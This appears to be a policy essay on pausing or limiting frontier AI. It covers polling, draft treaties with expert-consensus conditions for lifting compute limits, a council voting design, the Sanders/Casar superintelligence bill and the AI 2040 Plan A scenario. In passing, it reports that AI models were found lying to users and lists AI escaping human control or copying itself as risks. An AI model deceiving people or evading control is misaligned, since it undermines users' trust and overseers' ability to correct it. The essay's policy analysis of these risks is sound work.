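| CBS News/YouGov, September | What AI companies should do about the speed of research and development | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace |
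| Quinnipiac University, September | What AI companies should do about developing powerful systems, with the option to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated" | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace |
| AP-NORC, September | How fast AI technology is developing | 64% too fast, 27% about right |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | How fast AI is advancing | 71% too quickly, 21% about right |

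The CBS News and Quinnipiac polls took place within two weeks of each other, but support for stopping was two and a half times as high in Quinnipiac's. A likely reason is that Quinnipiac's question described a halt that would end once somebody had evaluated the systems, while CBS News didn't say how long a halt would last. People may be more willing to accept a restriction if they know what would end it. But neither poll found a majority for stopping, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* concludes that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

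Other polls appear to show much more support for a ban. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. These results can be consistent with CBS News's 12 per cent, because someone can oppose superintelligence or support a temporary pause without wanting AI development in general to stop.

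Krueger thinks the midterm elections in November show that voters want a pause on AI itself. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres. But people may oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills, so these votes are weaker evidence of opinion on AI research than the polls are.

Many people in both parties are concerned about AI, but Democrats more so than Republicans. In the October poll by The Economist and YouGov, 82 per cent of Democrats and 59 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In a CBS News poll, 68 per cent of Democrats and 41 per cent of Republicans said companies should slow down or stop. A Republican who thinks AI is moving too fast may still not want American companies to slow down, perhaps for the reason Bessent gives.

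Competition with China seems to matter less to the public than to the administration. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in an AP-NORC poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

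Polls like these are good evidence that many Americans would accept a restriction, but they don't show how much risk people would tolerate, because none of the five questions included a probability or the benefits people would give up. A government could find out by holding one of Fishkin's Deliberative Polls and asking participants to choose between specific levels of risk and delay. It would also have to consider people outside the United States, who make up about 96 per cent of the people a global catastrophe would affect.

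## How could a treaty or law make expert consensus the test for lifting restrictions?

A treaty or law that makes expert consensus the test for lifting restrictions has to specify who the experts are, what question they will answer, and what happens while they disagree. The last of these may matter most, because AI experts have disagreed for years and could easily continue to.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

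The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want only a few countries to have a say in changes, so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

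They leave the exact conditions for lifting the limits open to debate, but they suggest four:

- The alignment field has succeeded at solving alignment problems for years.
- There is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent people from misusing AI or spreading dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project develops AI with due caution.

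World leaders might add requirements about unemployment or the concentration of power.

The consensus in this list is narrower than the one in the Future of Life Institute's letter, because it concerns only whether alignment methods work. This is an advantage, since alignment researchers can judge an alignment method but have no special knowledge of whether export controls on chips will hold. However, somebody would still have to declare the consensus "established", and either the United States or China, the council's only two members, could presumably refuse.

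If no consensus forms, the limits stay in place. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough, so they prefer an agreement that can last for decades but leaders can end sooner. They also expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of somebody building superintelligence in secret against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. In that case, the limits could end even if no expert had changed their mind about alignment.

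### Four criteria for a good condition

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke examines much more closely how such an agreement could end. In his scenario, China and the members of NATO have agreed to limit training computation, but a few countries outside the agreement could still develop advanced AI. No country can shut down another's chips, so governments comply mainly to protect their reputations. Meeting a relaxation condition would raise the limit by a step, and a high enough limit would effectively end the agreement.

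Finke judges each possible condition by four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: governments meet the condition only when developers and society have dealt with the risks, even if somebody is trying to manipulate the result.
- *Verifiability*: everyone can tell whether the condition has come true, from evidence that all the parties trust.
- *Preservation of sovereignty*: a government that changes its mind about AI still has a plausible way out.
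- *Precedent*: something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

These criteria often conflict. Anyone can check whether five years have passed, but the passage of time isn't evidence of safety. A solution to alignment would be much more relevant but much harder to verify.

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. John F. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war, and governments this frightened accepted international inspections of their nuclear facilities. A less frightened government might well put sovereignty first. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’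 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

### Seven ways to end the limits

The agreement could set no condition for relaxing its limits. Under the general law of treaties, the parties could then end it if they all agreed. A country could also try to leave on the grounds that circumstances had changed fundamentally, for instance because a country outside the agreement was about to overtake its members. But the limits might last long after AI had become safe.

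A fixed time limit is easy to verify, and governments could use it as a stopgap while they worked on something better. But developers who expect the agreement to lapse can use the time to prepare to develop AI faster afterwards, and anyone who wants to influence the renewal knows when to lobby.

Many treaties let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its most important interests. Such a clause protects sovereignty but has little to do with whether AI is safe, and countries may disagree about whether an event was extraordinary.

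Governments could instead wait for a period without serious AI incidents. Such a period under the limits would be weak evidence that development would stay safe without them, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. One database that Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so a requirement of no incidents at all would probably never be met.

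If countries pooled their work in a single global project, developers would no longer have to race each other, and the limits could remain in force for everyone outside the project. But the project would still need its own rules for when to stop. If a particular country had to join before the limits could end, that country could keep the limits in place by staying out.

The limits could also depend on *preparedness*, Finke's term for everything that reduces the risks from AI, from alignment research to plans for mass unemployment. Expert consensus is one way to decide whether the world is prepared enough. Finally, governments could agree to the limits now and specify the conditions for relaxing them later.

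| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
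| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These are Finke's own judgements, and some are open to question. For example, he rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, but notes that people may disagree about whether an AI system or its user caused the harm.

The ranking of the criteria matters more than any single rating. If High counts as 3, Medium as 2 and Low as 1, and all four criteria matter equally, the fixed time limit comes first with 9 points and preparedness gets 8. If accuracy counts four times as much as precedent, sovereignty three times and verifiability twice, preparedness comes first with 23 and the time limit gets 19. So the case for using expert consensus depends on governments caring more about accuracy than about simplicity. The High rating for accuracy also depends on having a good measure of preparedness, which nobody has yet written.

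### What to ask an expert council

Finke suggests that the parties could appoint a council of AI safety experts that meets regularly, and raise the limit only with its approval. Its members could estimate the overall chance of a catastrophe or judge whether researchers had solved a list of technical problems.

To make the overall estimate, the council might compare the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. The paper says the agreement should end if extinction is substantially less likely with it than without it. This must be a slip, because that is when the agreement does the most good. Finke presumably means it should end once it no longer makes much difference.

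The corrected rule could still end the limits while development was dangerous. It would end them once the agreement no longer reduced the risk, which could happen because researchers had cut the risk of unrestricted development from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, or because secret projects had raised the risk under the agreement to 10 per cent as well. Development would be safe only in the first case, so the treaty should also set a maximum level of risk.

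Governments could reject the council's estimate without disputing the science, because they may tolerate different levels of risk or care about different harms. An estimate of extinction risk would do little to reassure a government that feared mass unemployment. Finke expects governments to see a binding estimate as a loss of sovereignty, which would make them less likely to sign.

A list of technical problems, such as producing AI with provable guarantees, leaves governments more control because they choose the problems in advance. But they might later decide that the list had omitted something, especially if AI had changed a great deal since then. They could also dispute whether a solution counted. Finke's model is the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards those prizes only after a proof has been published for two years and mathematicians generally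 accept it. A list therefore still requires consensus, though experts may find it easier to agree on one well-defined problem than on the safety of AI as a whole.

A treaty could allow the limit to be raised only if the council both accepted the solutions and put the remaining risk below the agreed maximum. This would be more accurate than using either condition alone, but any government unhappy with the decision would have two results to contest.

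### What earlier treaties did

No treaty that Finke surveyed has criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Most instead have rules for a country that wants to leave early.

| Agreement | Duration | How a country can leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years or so | Two years' notice, which ends the treaty for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
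| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, followed by a decision on extension | Extraordinary events | Made permanent in 1995; many countries don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Extraordinary events | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Extraordinary events | Nobody has left, but the United States and Russia accuse each other of violations |
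| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with an extension of up to 5 | Extraordinary events | Extended once; Russia suspended participation in 2023; expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | One year's notice, after the first three years | The United States has withdrawn twice |
| Vienna Convention, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | One year's notice, after the first four years | Nobody has left |

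This is unsurprising for weapons treaties, because countries don't expect nuclear or biological weapons to become safe. An AI agreement would be unusual in that its members would expect it to end. The Non-Proliferation Treaty comes closest, since its members had to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and a majority could make that decision. But they were judging whether they still wanted the treaty, and nobody asked scientists whether nuclear weapons had become less dangerous.

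The ozone agreements are a better model for using expert advice. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments committed themselves to studying the damage to the ozone layer but accepted no binding cuts in the chemicals responsible. They agreed on cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol, which requires its members to review their limits at least every four years with advice from expert panels. The member governments then decide whether to change the limits for chemicals the protocol already covers. They try to reach consensus first, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can make a change that binds all members.

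Finke would have governments limit AI at once and work out later when to relax the limits. This reverses the order used for ozone, where depletion was slow enough for governments to study it before restricting anything. AI could become dangerous while governments were still studying it.

Scientists advising on ozone mostly gave reasons to tighten the limits, and they could measure the ozone layer to see whether a policy was working. AI advisers would have to justify loosening the limits, using predictions about systems that the agreement had stopped anyone from building.

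### If experts are still divided after five years

Finke recommends that the AI agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would have to accept the conditions, which protects them from an organisation that is too strict or too lax. If they couldn't agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. With four months' notice, any country could leave because of extraordinary events.

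Suppose that in year five half the experts think alignment methods work and half do not. If governments have already agreed that the limit will rise only when there is an expert consensus, it stays where it is. But if they are still arguing about the conditions, they need a further agreement to extend the treaty, and Finke does not specify what happens if they cannot reach one. Since the treaty is due to end after five years, it would presumably lapse. A government could then escape the limits just by prolonging the argument and refusing the extension, even if no council had ever found development safe.

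This is the opposite of what the Future of Life Institute asks for in its letter. The simplest remedy would be to keep the limits in force until a stated majority of the parties adopted conditions for relaxing them, with a review every two years. However, some governments would refuse to sign such an agreement. Finke instead suggests naming a smaller group of countries whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase. This would make a deadlock less likely, but the treaty would still need a rule for what happens if the group is divided.

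An extension would also achieve less than it seems to. Finke's agreement limits only computation, and he expects algorithms to keep improving. If their efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a training run at the limit in year seven would be equivalent to one using about 2,200 times as much computation at the start. To keep the limit equally strict, the parties would have to lower it every year or restrict research as well.

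The four-month notice period is a further weakness, because a major power could abandon the arrangement within four months of deciding that the council was taking too long. Finke chose four months because the fastest completed data centre he found took about that long to build, so a member could respond if an outsider started to catch up. The period is shorter than the notice in most of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

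Smaller steps might help more than a longer deadline. Experts who are divided about superintelligence may still agree that it is safe to raise the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations for a few monitored projects. Those projects would produce evidence about the next step, much as research under the graded rules for recombinant DNA did. The parties would also need the power to lower the limit if the results were bad.

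### Appointing the council and counting its votes

Companies that want the limits lifted and groups that want to keep them will both try to influence the council. The voting rule affects how hard this is. Suppose the council has 20 members:

| Votes needed to lift the limits | Members that opponents must win over if all 20 think lifting is safe | Members that companies must win over if only 10 think so |
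|---|---|---|
| 11 of 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 18 of 20 | 3 | 8 |

A high threshold for approval makes it hard to buy enough votes to lift the restrictions, but fairly easy to buy enough to keep them in place. This is probably better than the reverse, because people can correct an unnecessary delay more easily than a catastrophe. The treaty therefore has to protect the council from opponents of AI as well as from companies.

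If the United States and China each appointed ten members who voted as their governments wished, the threshold of 18 would give both governments a veto. To prevent this, national science academies could nominate several hundred qualified people, each government could strike out a limited number, and a lottery could choose the council from the rest. Members could serve a single fixed term so that nobody votes with reappointment in mind, and they could agree not to work for an AI company for some years afterwards.

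A secret ballot would protect members from pressure and discourage bribery, since nobody could check how a bribed member had voted. The council should still publish the vote count and the dissenters' reasons. The treaty could also delay an increase for six months if at least two members described a specific route to catastrophe that the majority had not considered, giving the council time to investigate. The council would record more general objections without delaying the decision, since otherwise a small minority could block every increase.

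Governments also have to decide whether the council's approval is binding. If they can still refuse to raise the limit, its approval is necessary but not sufficient, and the final decision is political. Keeping that power would make the treaty easier for governments to sign, but developers could meet every scientific requirement and still not be allowed to go ahead.

### What happened when courts used a similar test

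American courts have long used agreement among scientists as a legal test. James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted to introduce the result of an early lie detector test that measured blood pressure. In 1923 an appeals court in Washington refused to allow it because the method had not gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Many courts adopted this rule.

The rule spared judges from evaluating the science themselves. But they had to decide which field a method belonged to, and that choice could determine whether the method counted as accepted. For example, people who administer lie detector tests may accept them more readily than psychologists do. The rule could also keep a sound new method out of court for years while scientists decided whether to accept it.

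The Supreme Court ended the general acceptance rule for federal courts in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Two families believed an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects, but lower courts had excluded their experts' analysis because it was not generally accepted. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress had enacted in 1975, had replaced the old test. The rules did not mention general acceptance, and the court thought such a rigid requirement conflicted with their permissive approach. Federal judges now treat general acceptance as one factor, along with whether anyone has tested a method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and how often it gives wrong results. Chief Justice William Rehnquist worried that judges would have to become "amateur scientists". Several states, including New York, still use the older test.

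A treaty could likewise treat consensus as one consideration among several. That would make sense if governments were more worried about missing the benefits of AI than about lifting the limits too soon. But when a court admits bad evidence, the mistake affects one case, and the other side can challenge the expert in front of the jury. A mistake about superintelligence might be irreversible, so it seems safer to require test results and known error rates in addition to consensus than to accept them as a substitute. Governments would still have to choose which field's consensus counts, because alignment researchers and machine-learning researchers in general could give different answers.

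### A law that does not wait for experts

Senator Bernie Sanders has quoted the letter's test in a bill without making it the legal condition. A March 2026 draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) mentions the call for "broad scientific consensus" among its reasons for stopping construction of new data centres. But in the version that went to the U.S. Senate (2026) on 25 March, construction could resume once Congress had passed a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", and Congress would decide whether a law did so.

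Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence permanently, so only another act of Congress could allow it, whatever scientists came to believe. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A board of AI experts would independently advise the agency but would have no vote on when the pause ended.

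It would be easy to verify that the agency existed and had published its rules, but this would be a poor measure of safety. An administration could end the pause quickly by adopting weak rules if it disliked regulation, or prolong it by adopting none if it disliked AI. The agency would still have some control after the pause, because companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it.

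The definition of superintelligence could cause problems much sooner. The sponsors' summary defines it to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes it as AI that exceeds human ability. If matching people is enough, a court might conclude that some existing models are illegal. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the ability to deceive humans. Scher and colleagues reported in 2025 that models were already lying to their users.

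Finke suggests that a treaty restricting only the abilities that make AI dangerous, such as copying itself without help, might not need conditions for lifting restrictions, because safe systems would never have been illegal. But nobody knows how to define those abilities well enough to stop developers from getting around the definition.

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 23 September 2026, before it had a number. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, but Cappelletti reported that it was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

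### Superintelligence in 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes how governments could delay superintelligence by about ten years. The project is the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. It calls its proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed some of the writing, the plan works roughly as follows:

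1. The United States and China locate about 98.5 per cent of the world's existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect.
2. From the early 2030s, companies develop more capable AI below a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate.
3. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that is about as capable as the best human experts, and keep it in secure data centres.
4. Over the following years, this AI helps researchers solve alignment.
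5. Around 2040, when people are very certain that AI is aligned, they give it control over decisions such as the use of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

The plan would let AI improve before experts reach a consensus on superintelligence, because its supporters think a long halt would fail. They point to the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, which fell apart after about thirty years, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention have lasted for more than fifty. If China hid the remaining 1.5 per cent of the chips, it might be able to build a dangerous system in somewhat more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let small groups do what now takes a huge data centre. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* quotes the project's view that even a well-run full pause could plausibly collapse "within a decade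 or so". If that is right, experts would have to agree before the treaty collapsed, and a consensus that took thirty years to form would probably come too late.

Critics have focused on how the American and Chinese governments would settle disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an episode from the scenario, set in 2031, in which a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries. The scenario's general rule is that a practice becomes illegal if most countries, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

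The critic objects that countries sign agreements to avoid settling everything by force. Under the plan, each country could cripple the other's AI industry if the deal broke down. One of the scenario's authors replies that the team debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure, and considers even this arrangement better than the present race.

An expert council could supply part of the missing procedure, but the critic doubts that experts could give a clear enough signal. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show both sides that missiles are coming. It would work much less well if the only warning came from a panel of experts known for disagreeing. This is a strong objection to letting a council trigger retaliation, which has to happen quickly. It matters less for a decision to raise a limit, which can wait until the experts have settled their disagreements.

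Plan A would also make any consensus more informative. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, told Axios' *First look* that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work. Independent experts would then not have to rely on the evidence companies chose to release.

The plan still needs something like a consensus at the end, when people have to be certain enough about alignment to hand over control. Astral Codex Ten suggests that if the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure about superintelligence, people should give them that long. By then the most capable experts on AI safety would be AI systems, so people would need good reason to trust them before relying on their answer.
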